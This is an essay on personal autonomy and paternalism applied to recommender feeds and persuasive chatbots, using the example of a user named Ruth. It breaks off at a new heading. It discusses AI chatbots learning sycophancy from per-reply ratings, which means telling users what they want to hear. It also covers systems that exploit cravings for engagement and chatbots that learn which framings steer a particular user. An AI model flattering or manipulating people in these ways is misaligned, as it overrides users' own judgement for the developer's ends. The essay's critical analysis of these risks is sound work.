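# Autonomy and the predictive optimisation of human choices in recommender and persuasion systems

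## Systems that predict and steer choices, and what autonomy means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos or products for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. A persuasion system, today usually a chatbot, is software set up or trained to change what a person believes or does. Most systems of both kinds use predictive optimisation, which means they choose what to show or say to maximise a predicted human response. Billions of people use feeds that work this way. In 2018 the YouTube executive Neal Mohan said that recommendations accounted for over 70 per cent of watch time on the site, and *Beyond Personalization* (Neidhardt 2026) still cites this company figure to convey the scale. The philosophical worry about these systems concerns personal autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own choices and reasons.

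### One evening on a video feed

Suppose Ruth opens a video app at half past nine. She means to watch for ten minutes and be asleep by ten.

In the typical design that Neidhardt describes, the platform holds roughly a billion items. A fast filter that needs little computation selects about a thousand that Ruth might plausibly like, a more demanding model ranks the best of those, and about ten reach her screen. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) explains that platforms remove or flag items that break their rules before this selection begins.

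For each candidate, a model then estimates the probability of each thing Ruth might do with it. X published the code behind its feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the model takes in a user's likes, replies, time spent, blocks and mutes. From these it predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or share a post, visit a profile or play more than half of a video, and how likely they are to mute, block or report.

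These estimates are about Ruth, but most of the evidence for them comes from other people. Brown calls the reasoning actuarial, like an insurer's: people with some property have engaged with a certain type of content, and Ruth has that property, so she will probably engage with it too. The property need not be one she would recognise as part of herself; for example, having recently bought a novelty sweater may count for more than her age.

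The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the items by the total, then adjusts the order somewhat for variety. Ruth cooks, and her top item is a clip about sharpening knives. She watches it twice to the end and flicks past some football. Autoplay starts the next clip. The platform records all of this and trains its models on it, so tomorrow's candidates will include more clips about knives. Neidhardt argues that, over time, this loop can reinforce even small preferences.

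Ruth meant to stop using her phone at ten, but she puts it down at half past eleven, cross with herself. The log records two hours of strong engagement but not her intention to stop earlier. Engagement is the industry's term for the recorded behaviour (clicks, viewing time, likes, comments) that a system is optimised for.

Companies could optimise for something other than engagement. Neidhardt describes engagement as a design choice that became the default because it is easy to measure, immediately available and closely tied to advertising revenue, while learning or well-being is much harder to observe. Platforms also differ in which behaviour they count. YouTube moved from clicks to expected watch time in 2012, and TikTok's underlying objective, according to Neidhardt, is long-term retention, or keeping people coming back.

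### What changes when the system writes the message

The next evening Ruth tries a chatbot that a sleep-coaching company has set up to get customers into bed by ten. The chatbot writes new messages for Ruth as they talk, whereas the video app could only choose among clips that other people had made. If she types that late evening is the only time she has to herself, the next message can address that, perhaps with an idea for freeing half an hour in the morning. The video feed also adapts, but the app can learn very little from Ruth's swipes about why she swiped. She tells the chatbot her reasons in her own words, which gives it the information a persuader most needs.

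The two kinds of system have begun to merge. Neidhardt gives the example of a visitor to Vienna with two children, three hours, €50 and a chance of rain. An older recommender returns a ranked list of attractions, while a conversational one suggests a route and an indoor alternative, explains the trade-offs, and refines the plan as the visitor replies. The conversational system still ranks options internally. Neidhardt lists greater persuasive power and loss of user agency among the new risks, but does not measure either.

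Like the feed, the chatbot has a human response somewhere in its objective. Developers usually train chat models on people's ratings of their replies. A separate model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the chatbot towards replies with a high predicted rating. A company could replace the predicted rating with another reward, such as whether the customer logged off by ten. Or it could skip the extra training and instruct an existing model to persuade. Nobody would then compute the probability that Ruth will comply, and the optimisation for human response would have happened earlier, when the developer trained the model.

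### Forecasting, selecting and changing

People who complain that "the algorithm knows me" or "the algorithm controls me" often run together three activities that can come apart.

Forecasting a choice means estimating what somebody will do. A researcher with a copy of Ruth's viewing history could predict what she will watch tonight without influencing it. Selecting means using such estimates to decide what she sees. Changing the chooser means altering Ruth's tastes, habits or beliefs so that she would respond differently to the same clips next month.

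Let *P(r | x, θ)* be the probability that a person in state *θ* gives response *r* when shown item *x*, where *θ* stands for everything about the person that affects the response. Forecasting means computing this probability. Selecting means computing it for many different items and showing the one with the highest value. Changing the chooser means that showing *x* changes *θ*, and with it the probabilities of later responses.

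A system can therefore predict choices accurately without influencing them. If Ruth would watch any cooking clip for two minutes, a model could predict her viewing time perfectly and still gain nothing by choosing between cooking clips, because selection can affect her response only where it varies from item to item. Conversely, a platform that puts one video at the top of everybody's screen may shift a great deal of viewing without predicting what any individual will do. Evidence that a system predicts people well is therefore not enough to show that it steers them. Even if it does steer their choices one evening, it may not have changed what they want.

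A system can change the person choosing without anyone intending it. If the objective is Ruth's continued use over months, items that change her into someone who returns more often raise the score, and a system that plans over that period could come to favour them. Changing her adds nothing to the score if the objective is a single click. It is less clear whether present systems favour such items on any scale. Neidhardt reads the evidence as showing that recommenders more often amplify existing preferences than create new ones.

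It can also be hard to tell whether a recommender system has changed a person or helped her learn something about herself. Brown discusses the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines to her. Brown counts this as a gain in self-understanding because the recommendations prompted her to ask a question that she then answered for herself. But users rarely know why a system recommended an item, so a person may think her feed reveals something deep about her when it reflects her postcode.

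People sometimes welcome a change in their preferences. Someone may use a music service to acquire a taste for jazz. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) reject a general ban on systems that change preferences because users often consent to the change. They propose that recommenders learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about what to prefer. Philosophers had been working with a closely related idea for fifty years.

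### Wanting to want

Ruth was free on the night of the knives in the sense that nobody stopped her from doing what she wanted, and she could have put the phone down. John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), distinguishes this freedom, the ability to act without constraint, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentically hers.

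In 1971, Harry Frankfurt proposed the most influential way of drawing that line. Course notes from Pomona College set out his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is whichever first-order desire moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is stronger, because it is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves her. Frankfurt illustrates a second-order desire without a second-order volition with a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving, to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug.

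Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving; when he does, he acts against his will. The addict Frankfurt calls a wanton never considers whether he wants his cravings. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, but that his will is not free, because he would crave the drug whatever he thought about it. For Frankfurt, freedom of the will requires that a person be "free to want what he wants to want", as quoted in a University of Notre Dame handout.

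Ruth may hate the habit, may never have thought about it, or may have decided that two hours of knife videos is a fine end to a hard day. Her viewing log could be the same in each case. There is some evidence that disliking such a habit is common. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which participants could set screen-time limits that they could not easily override. About 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks without any reward, and use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks.

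Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, as Christman points out in the *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view specifically about autonomy. The textbook *Exotic Journeys* quotes his example of a person who wants to learn to ski and discovers that the wish comes from envy of an athletic brother. He can now wish that envy did not move him, or he can reaffirm the desire. If he identifies with what moves him, the motive is authentically his. Dworkin adds the condition of procedural independence, which requires that the person reached this attitude without being manipulated or deceived by others. A smoker who embraces the habit because the industry hid the danger fails this condition, even if he embraces it sincerely.

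Dworkin later dropped the requirement that a person identify with her motives. Many people have traits they disapprove of that are still fully theirs. On his revised view, quoted in Salloch's *Ecological preferences and patient autonomy* (2024), autonomy depends on "the capacity to raise the question" of whether to identify with one's reasons or reject them, and the judgement concerns a whole way of living more than any single decision. This shifts attention from what Ruth thinks of her habit to whether she can still step back and question it. Autoplay looks worse on the revised view than on the original, since it removes the pause in which the question might come up.

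The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes two objections to the whole approach. The first is that it leads to a regress. If a second-order desire makes a first-order desire a person's own, something else must make the second-order desire her own, and so on. Frankfurt replies that the regress ends when a person commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. The second objection concerns manipulation. A hypnotist could implant the second-order desire, and the person would still pass Frankfurt's test, because it considers only how her desires fit together now and not where they came from. Christman responds by making the history of a person's desires part of the test. The manipulation objection seems more serious for feeds and chatbots. If months of exposure can shape what Ruth wants, they may also shape what she wants to want, and her approval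 of the feed would then be weak evidence that it had not undermined her autonomy.

### Circumstances that support self-government

So far the account has covered only what happens in Ruth's mind. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, argue that this is only half of autonomy. A person also needs what they call substantive independence, which means that her social and relational circumstances must support her in governing herself.

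They take the idea from Marina Oshana, whose cases they discuss in an earlier chapter of the same book, *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (2021). Oshana imagines a woman who chooses a subservient marriage, reflects on it and finds it wholly gratifying, but has no say over money or major decisions and no means of changing her situation. She would pass Frankfurt's test, but Oshana says she lacks autonomy because other people control how she lives. Oshana's conditions for substantive independence include basic security, the ability to hold unpopular values without reprisal, and freedom from misinformation that limits a person's control over her life.

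Power can matter to autonomy even when nobody uses it. Rubel and colleagues give the case of a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, so nobody interferes with her, but she still depends on his goodwill. By the same reasoning, Ruth's autonomy is still in question even if her feed happens to show her only what she would endorse on reflection, if the company could change the ranking tomorrow and she would have no say and nowhere else to go. Rubel and colleagues also compare digital platforms with casinos, because both use conditioning to create an artificial dependency.

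Christman raises a serious objection to conditions of this kind. If a person cannot count as autonomous in a way of life she has freely chosen, the concept stops being neutral and starts to favour the lives a particular theorist approves of. A company could then use it to justify overriding Ruth for her own good. Rubel and colleagues decline to choose between the camps and require both procedural and substantive independence, on the grounds that the two camps usually agree about which treatment wrongs people. That is reasonable for most cases, but the hard ones for predictive systems tend to be those where a person's own endorsement and her circumstances support different conclusions about her autonomy.

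### Three questions

Suppose Ruth thinks it over and decides that her late evenings are worth the tiredness, while the sleep company has good evidence that they harm her. Frankfurt and Dworkin wanted their accounts to identify the decisions that deserve protection from paternalism (overriding people's choices for their own good). Her considered decision seems to qualify, but an impulsive one may not. Whether an impulsive decision deserves protection even if it doesn't qualify depends on how much of autonomy is sovereignty (having the final say over one's own affairs) and how much is non-alienation (having a life that fits one's deep commitments).

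Any conflict between selecting by predicted response and that respect has to come from how the system uses the prediction. Ruth's friends also predict what she will like, and she is pleased when one of them brings the right wine. If the feed's predictions are good, it arguably gives her what she would have picked. A conflict could arise, for instance, if the system's score counts two hours of viewing as a success whether or not Ruth wanted to want them.

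A recommender system can also shape the behaviour it predicts. The forecast that Ruth will watch knife clips comes true partly because the app keeps showing them to her. If a year of this gives her a real passion for knives, she may say the recommendations are excellent, and it is unclear whether her present or earlier tastes should decide if she is right.

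## The freedom to act against one's own interest

Even if the sleep company is right that Ruth's late evenings do her more harm than good, it isn't obvious that anyone but Ruth should decide when they end. Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote a famous defence of choosing badly in *Notes from Underground* (1864), a short novel narrated by a bitter former civil servant known as the underground man.

### The advantage missing from the table

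Dostoevsky was replying to Nikolai Chernyshevsky, as Young (2012) explains in a lecture on the novel. Chernyshevsky's novel *What Is to Be Done?* promoted rational egoism, the doctrine that people pursue their own advantage and go wrong only when they misjudge what it is. According to *Fyodor Dostoevsky and the Ungrateful Biped*, the young reformers Chernyshevsky admired think that calculated self-interest governs everyone, including themselves, and therefore makes people completely predictable.

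The underground man answers them in chapters 7 and 8 of part I. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The reformers hold that nobody who understood his real interests could knowingly act against them.
2. But people have always done so. They knew what was good for them, nobody forced them, and they still took a harder and more absurd road.
3. Either all these people were mad or the reformers' list of human interests is incomplete. The list contains prosperity, wealth, freedom, peace and so on, and the reformers drew it up from statistical averages.
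4. The missing item is a person's own free choice, "however wild it may be". People will sacrifice anything on the list for it, so by the reformers' own measure it is the greatest advantage of all.
5. Adding it to the list doesn't help, because what the person wants is to be able to go against whatever the list recommends.

The reformers already count freedom among the goods a planner might supply. But the underground man wants the right to desire even something very stupid, without being obliged to desire only what is sensible.

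In chapter 8 he imagines that the reformers have succeeded, and that science has found the formula for every human desire and printed the results like a table of logarithms. He asks who would want to choose by rule, and says that a person who did so would be no more than a piano key. The reformers protest that they aren't touching his will and only want it to coincide, of its own accord, with his interests. He replies that twice two makes four without his will. A company that says its feed only shows Ruth what she would have picked anyway makes much the same defence as the reformers.

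Spite, however, is a poor way to escape a forecast. A man who always does the opposite of what he is told is easier to predict than most people. His contrariness is part of his state *θ*, so a system can get him to bed by recommending that he stay up. The underground man anticipates this and says that he will go mad on purpose if the reformers can calculate his curses too. But someone who gives up his reason to prove that he can choose loses most of his ability to choose. (Whether a person can always defy a prediction that he has heard is a separate problem.) So we should not equate freedom with unpredictability. Ruth's friends may know that she will order the fish, but she still makes that choice herself.

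A further objection is that the value of free choice can be included in the table after all. Let *w(x)* be how well option *x* serves Ruth's welfare, and let *a* be the value of her having chosen for herself. If she picks the worse option *b*, the total is *w(b) + a*. If somebody imposes the better option *g*, the total is *w(g)*. A planner who wants the highest total should leave her alone whenever *a > w(g) − w(b)*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* makes the related point that a theory that judges acts by their results can become equivalent to one founded on autonomy if it counts autonomy among the good results.

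The underground man is therefore wrong that no table can include his advantage. It is an unusual entry, though, because the planner can't supply it. Ruth gets *a* only when the planner stands back, so ranking the options can't identify one that contains the most *a*. And once free choice is given a value, a large enough gap between *g* and *b* outweighs it, and the planner may impose *g*. The underground man seems to want to claim that the decision belongs to him whatever the totals are. His spite doesn't support that claim, so it needs other arguments.

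### Whose decision it is

John Stuart Mill had published a calmer defence five years earlier. In *On Liberty* (1859), he holds that people answer to society only for conduct that affects the interests of others. When their conduct affects only themselves, others may do no more than advise, instruct, persuade or avoid them. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two kinds of argument in Mill. The first is utilitarian. A voluntary choice is evidence that the chooser finds the thing desirable, or at least endurable, so interference will usually do more harm than good. The second gives free choice an absolute value.

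Dworkin observes that the utilitarian argument can establish only a presumption against interference. Accurate prediction weakens that presumption, because if a model could forecast how Ruth will feel tomorrow better than she can, her choice would no longer be the best evidence of what is good for her. Prediction doesn't weaken the argument from the value of free choice. Mill thought a person's way of arranging his life best "because it is his own mode", and it is still his own when a model can forecast better than he can.

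In 2000, Seana Shiffrin explained why paternalism is insulting even when the paternalist is right. The paternalist substitutes her own judgement, which she considers superior, for another person's on a matter that is that person's to decide. This need not involve force. If the video app hid cooking clips from Ruth after ten to protect her sleep, that would be paternalistic on Shiffrin's account, even if Ruth could still find them by searching. An ordinary engagement feed isn't paternalistic, because the company isn't acting for Ruth's good. It is hardly better, though, since the company still disregards her judgement, and does so for its own benefit.

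Shiffrin's own example came from contract law. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts, and critics call this paternalist. She thinks the label is misleading, because a court can refuse in order to avoid helping to enforce exploitation, whatever it thinks of the signer's judgement. Similarly, an app company that rejects casino advertisements because its owners want no part in gambling is not judging its users incompetent.

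Jeremy Waldron's argument for a right to do wrong shows how somebody can be entitled to make a choice that she has no good reason to make. *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of Pomona College class notes on his article, relies on the difference between a liberty and a claim-right. A person has a liberty to do something if she has no duty not to do it, and a claim-right against interference if other people have a duty not to stop her. A rich woman who refuses to help her desperate brother may have a duty to help him, and so no liberty to refuse, but everyone else still has a duty not to take the money from her purse. Waldron was writing about moral wrongs, but the same distinction applies to unwise choices, so the fact that Ruth ought to be asleep doesn't by itself permit somebody else to put her to bed.

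Waldron also makes the stronger claim, which Pomona College separates from the first, that the nature of rights means there must be rights to do wrong. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) denies this, arguing that people can make significant choices and form their characters by choosing among permissible options, provided those options differ enough from one another. Applied to prudence, this would mean that Ruth loses nothing important if she may choose freely among twenty healthy dinners. The argument works less well for prudence, because somebody has to decide which options count as sensible, and disputes about unwise choices are usually about exactly that.

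The distinction between sovereignty and non-alienation comes from Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). Enoch imagines that his daughter sometimes won't pass him the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. He appreciates her concern but explains that it is his body and his life, and that he would like the salt. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, even though none of his deep commitments depends on how salty his dinner is. The violation is one of sovereignty, because she has denied him the last say over something that is his to decide.

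Enoch illustrates non-alienation by comparing two conscious patients who refuse a blood transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist who refuses on religious grounds. The other refuses out of an anxiety that he doesn't identify with. A doctor who gives blood to either patient overrides a refusal, but Enoch thinks treating the Christian Scientist is more problematic because it also attacks the commitments around which she has built her life.

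Enoch argues that hypothetical consent, meaning what a person would agree to if she were, say, conscious, calmer or better informed, can satisfy a concern for non-alienation but not one for sovereignty. If an unconscious patient would have refused blood because of her faith, that is a reason not to give it to her. But once the decision about salt is Enoch's and he has made it, what he would have said under other conditions is irrelevant.

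A model that predicts what Ruth would approve of on reflection is estimating her hypothetical consent. A very good estimate might help the company serve her deep commitments, perhaps better than she does herself, but it would not give the company her authority to decide when she goes to bed. Sovereignty may well also be what the underground man found missing from the table.

Enoch leaves open the crucial question of whether sovereignty matters in its own right or only because people who have the last say usually end up with lives that fit their commitments. If it matters only for the second reason, a good enough predictor of Ruth's commitments would make her last say unnecessary. Enoch also doesn't treat sovereignty as untouchable. He imagines a composer who insists that an apparent mistake in her score is not a mistake. Her friends might correct it anyway, out of loyalty to her deeper musical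 commitments, but they couldn't claim to be respecting her sovereignty. In a later article, Enoch writes that an autonomous life is, other things being equal, better for being autonomous, which sounds more like a weighty entry in the table than a reason to discard the table.

English law applies the same idea by separating the ability to decide from the quality of the decision. Under section 1(4) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision "merely because he makes an unwise decision". According to the Act's official explanatory notes, a person who is able to decide is entitled to decide irrationally or eccentrically, even if others think the result is bad for him.

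The Act also sets the order in which to proceed. Others must first assume that a person has capacity, and must take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she can't. Only if she lacks capacity may someone decide for her, in her best interests, and that person must still consider whether a less restrictive option would work. Parliament did not write the Act for video feeds, but a company that inferred from Ruth's bad choices that it should start choosing for her would be reversing that order.

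### When a choice may not be fully one's own

The case for letting people act against their own interest assumes that they know what they are doing. Joel Feinberg's soft paternalism addresses the cases where they don't. Arneson (1980) quotes him in *Mill versus Paternalism* as saying that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it has to intervene temporarily to find out whether the conduct is voluntary. Ignorance, compulsion and immaturity are the standard reasons for doubting that a choice is voluntary.

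Mill's unsafe bridge is the usual illustration. If someone is about to step onto it and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the walker speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist holds him back long enough to learn whether he knows the bridge is unsafe, and lets him go if he does and still wants to cross.

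Weakness of will fits this scheme badly. Ruth is an adult, she knows it is past ten, and nobody is forcing her to watch. Mill briefly makes an exception for a person in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents the full use of reflection, and two hours of autoplay might well produce one. But novels and football matches are absorbing too, and if absorption made a choice unfree, people would freely choose few of the ways they spend their evenings. It seems more reasonable to treat absorption as grounds for a short interruption, such as a prompt for Ruth to confirm that she wants to go on, and then to accept her answer.

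Enoch considers a harder case, in which a committed Christian Scientist, frightened of dying, gives in to temptation and asks for a blood transfusion. Enoch is clear that the doctors should give it to him, and suggests sovereignty as one possible reason. On that reading, a weak choice still has authority because the person actually made it. But if the patient is unconscious and the doctors know only that he would have given in, Enoch isn't sure what they should do. That uncertainty matters for systems that predict a person will give in to temptation and act on the prediction before the person has chosen anything.

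Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, thinks it is hopeless to look for a line between voluntary and involuntary choices. She would have governments ban cigarettes, cut restaurant portions and limit how much debt people can run up. Her argument starts with a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he won't listen, she thinks any decent person would pull his arm away. She argues that many bad choices are like his, errors about how to reach goals the person already has, and that education often fails to correct them because people can know a fact without appreciating it. She would therefore judge a restriction only by whether it does more good than harm, counting people's resentment as a harm. She denies that this is disrespectful, since assessing somebody's abilities accurately is no insult. She objects to nudges, which change how choices are presented while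 leaving every option open, because they manipulate people and still allow harmful choices such as smoking.

Conly's case is overwhelming for antifreeze and at least respectable for cigarettes. Companies can rely on it less, because she is defending public laws passed by elected governments, whose members are not themselves tempted by the choice they regulate. A company that earns money from Ruth's viewing time faces a different temptation every night, which is to keep her watching.

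Conly makes exceptions for spouses and careers, which she would not let the state choose, partly because nobody can predict who will succeed. A film studio's assessment of Fred Astaire began "can't sing, can't act", and J. K. Rowling received twelve rejections. Conly adds that people can be happy in work they aren't especially good at, and that they would lose a great deal if held back. Still, the argument from unpredictability weakens as prediction improves. Anyone who wants to protect the freedom to choose a career regardless needs a reason that doesn't depend on poor predictions, and sovereignty is the obvious one.

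### Against welfare, against goals and against expectations

"Acting against one's own interest" can mean several things, and the underground man enjoys doing all of them at once. A person may act against her welfare, by damaging her health or income. She may act against her considered goals, the ones she would affirm on reflection. Or she may act against what other people expect of her, which may harm neither her welfare nor her goals.

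A choice can go against a person's welfare, their considered goals or other people's expectations, and it often goes against one but not the others. A nurse who volunteers for a war zone risks her welfare to pursue a considered goal. Someone who means to watch videos for ten minutes but watches for two hours, on a night when she can sleep late, defeats her goal without harming herself. A quiet man who takes up ballroom dancing at sixty may be defying only his children's expectations.

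The case for helping is strongest when someone is defeating her own considered goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such help weak paternalism, which corrects mistaken means but leaves people's ends alone. A weak paternalist would restrain a man who jumps from a window because he expects to float, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. A strong paternalist would restrain both. The fact that a choice is unexpected gives nobody a reason to interfere. But predictive models are best placed to detect unusual choices, and a log of behaviour may look the same whether a person has relapsed or changed her mind.

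### What a system would owe

If people have a claim against interference with their unwise choices, a system should keep those choices reachable. A feed that picks ten clips out of a billion does not interfere with anyone merely by leaving a clip out. But a user should be able to get that clip by asking for it, and the company should not bury it for the user's own good without saying so.

The company should also avoid exploiting her weaknesses. Mill thought society must tolerate gambling, but hesitated over the keeper of a gambling-house, who makes a living by encouraging it. He argued for restricting such people on the grounds that nobody loses anything by choosing, wisely or foolishly, free from those who "stimulate their inclinations for interested purposes". He declined to say whether this justified punishing the keeper but not the gambler. He was firmer about alcohol dealers, whose interest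 in excessive drinking he called a real evil that justified special restrictions on them. A system that selects what to show by predicted response can exploit weaknesses as the keeper does, without anyone intending it, because a craving raises the probability of a click just as a considered wish does.

Finally, once Ruth has decided, the system shouldn't override her, even if a model correctly predicts that she will regret her decision. This follows from Shiffrin's account of paternalism and from Enoch's account of sovereignty. Feinberg's exceptions still apply, so when a choice is a child's or is made in ignorance, the system may be justified in stopping the person long enough to check.

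None of this rules out a warning. Mill would let the state require a label on poison, since the buyer can't wish not to know that it is poisonous. Where harm is possible but not certain, he thinks only the person at risk can judge whether the risk is worth taking, so others should warn her but not stop her. A company arguably owes Ruth a warning when it knows of a danger that she doesn't.

A warning can become a way of steering someone, though, even when it is true. People are more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive than when they hear that 10 per cent die. A chatbot that learned which kind of wording worked on Ruth, and used it to get her to go to bed, would be steering her in this way. To keep to a warning, the chatbot should present the facts in the same way whatever she is likely to do about them. It should also stop once she has heard them,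 because repeating the reminder every night for a month would treat her answer as if it didn't count.

### A gambler and an accountant

Daniel gave up betting two years ago and asked his betting apps to lock him out. Late one night, after losing his job, he goes looking for odds. In a feed that ranks by predicted response, few items could score higher than a betting offer, which makes Daniel the clearest case for the duty not to exploit a weakness. The company respects his final say by keeping the lock on. The duty to keep options reachable does not favour showing him the offer, because Daniel himself put betting out of reach.

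The case is harder if Daniel asks the company to remove the lock. What he wanted two years ago and what he wants tonight both have some claim to be respected. A delay of a few days fits Feinberg's rule, because it interferes only temporarily, to find out whether the request is settled. If Daniel still wants the lock off after that, the company should remove it, with a warning. Some will find this too lenient, since addiction is close to compulsion and a few days may not be enough to tell whether his request is settled.

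Daniel could also ask in advance for a lifelong ban on betting. Mill held that the law is right not to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because that person would give up all his future freedom in a single act. Someone who accepts a lifelong betting ban gives up very little freedom by comparison, so it seems acceptable for a company to offer one to people who want it.

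Ines, a forty-year-old accountant, plans to leave a secure job and make pots for a living. The move goes against her family's expectations and probably her financial welfare, but it fits her considered goals, since she has been thinking about it for years. Suppose a chatbot's developer has good data showing that four in five people who make such a move regret it within two years. The chatbot may tell her this and point out how long her savings will last. But the figure describes people who resemble her on paper, and she may know things about herself that the data leave out. If she then asks for help with her resignation letter, the chatbot should help her write a good one. Bringing every later conversation back to her pension would replace her judgement with the developer's. The duty not to exploit a weakness also applies here, since a platform could make a good deal of money by encouraging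 her daydream and selling her courses.

Daniel and Ines differ in what each has decided about their own life. A system can't tell them apart by the size of the potential loss or the oddness of the choice, and the most direct way for it to learn what they have decided is to let them say it.

### Training assistants for long-term well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) apply this old argument to chatbots in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that developers should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. They blame current training for sycophancy, or unjustified agreement, because raters judge one reply at a time and tend to reward agreeable ones. Models therefore learn to tell people what they want to hear. This does little harm when a user wants a summary, but more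 when a user asks whether to leave their husband.

Under the proposal, a user would choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. The coach would have to give a brief reason for any disagreement, based on her stated goals or the evidence, and she could always overrule it. If it detected that she was repeatedly seeking reassurance or losing sleep, it could slow the conversation down and point out the pattern without refusing to continue. Nearly all of this counts as warning in the sense above.

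The training itself is more awkward because it may still involve predictive optimisation. Anderson and colleagues describe training signals at different costs. Developers could cheaply score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's side. For more money, they could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out, and reward the assistant for better predicted outcomes. The most expensive method compares whole conversations by the regret or clarity that people report afterwards. Rewarding predicted outcomes aims at something later and better for the user than engagement, but Enoch's point still applies, because predicting that Ruth will be glad of a choice doesn't mean that she made it.

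The paper sets out four opposing views. The first is that ordinary preference training is the right default, because an assistant devoted to people's well-being would feel intrusive or moralising. The second is that long-term outcomes are too noisy to train on and that measuring them invites surveillance. The third is that any such target is paternalistic and imposes contested values. The fourth is that companies can solve the problem through product design without changing the training. Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by letting users choose the mode, see what it optimises for and leave it. This is a substantial answer because opting in is actual consent, and Enoch thinks hypothetical consent cannot replace actual consent where sovereignty is at stake. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and the framing of the choice can still steer people into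 a mode.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes making human flourishing a technical target at every stage of development, starting with the selection of training data, and not only in one optional mode. The group includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They share the worry about paternalism, and distinguish consented guidance, in which users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. They accept that some people will want a system that simply follows instructions. It is hard to see how such people could fully have one if developers had already built a picture of flourishing into the training data, since every mode of the model would inherit it.

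How training treats a user's decision to overrule the coach also matters a good deal. If Ines rejects its advice and reports regret a year later, a score based on regret will count the conversation as a failure. Training on many such scores would favour replies that make people like Ines less likely to reject the coach's advice. Developers could leave these conversations out, but would then ignore some of the worst outcomes. Anderson and colleagues would make users' agency a separate target and put explicit limits on manipulation, but they do not say how to score a user's rejection of advice.

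## How systems infer what people want from what they do

A company would have to find out what Ruth had decided about her evenings before it could respect her decision. Most platforms record what she does and treat it as evidence of what she wants, instead of asking her.

### The ranking score

The score that orders a typical feed is a weighted sum of predicted responses:

*score(x) = w₁ · P(r₁ | x, θ) + w₂ · P(r₂ | x, θ) + … + wₙ · P(rₙ | x, θ)*

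Here *P(r | x, θ)* is again the probability that a person in state *θ* gives response *r* to item *x*, and each weight *w* is a number the company chooses for that kind of response. A model learns the probabilities from behaviour, but it can't learn the weights in the same way because they express how much the company cares about, say, a comment compared with a click.

Suppose the app is choosing between two posts for Ruth. Post A is a quarrel about whether dishwashers ruin good knives, and post B is a slow lesson on filleting fish. The model estimates a 0.40 probability that Ruth will click on A and a 0.10 probability that she will comment on it. For B, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.01. If a click has weight 1 and a comment has weight 5, A scores 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 and B scores 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, so the app ranks A above B.

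The company now starts asking some users whether a post was worth their time, and trains a model to predict the answer. The predicted probability that Ruth would say yes is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. With a weight of 2, this adds 0.40 to A's score and 1.20 to B's, so B now scores higher, at 1.55 to A's 1.30.

B comes first only if the survey weight is above 1.375, so changing the weight from 1 to 2 changes the ranking even though Ruth is the same person. The company can't tell from her clicks, comments and survey answers which weight is right, so whoever sets it decides what Ruth counts as wanting. The company could test which weight brings more people back the next day, but it would then have decided that coming back is what matters.

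Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), reported that X added real weights to its public code on 13 August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the same code, explains that the model predicts about sixty kinds of response to each post. A like has weight 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. Antipov's headline is misleading because these weights multiply predicted probabilities, not actions that have already happened. If Ruth has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.2 per cent chance of copying its link, the two add 0.05 and 0.04 to its score. Rare responses need large weights to affect how posts are ranked, so each weight mixes a correction for rarity with a judgement about what the response is worth, and outsiders can't easily separate the two.

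The weights also change often. In the formula that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, based on the figures in NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, a reply counted 54 times as much as a like. By August 2026, it counted ten times as much. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, an X user who follows the code, lists four changes between August and December 2026 to the weight on a predicted tap of "not interested", which went from −43.2 to −55.72. Some of these changes may be recalibration as the models improve, but what people mean by replying is unlikely to have changed fivefold in three years.

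### What revealed preference assumes

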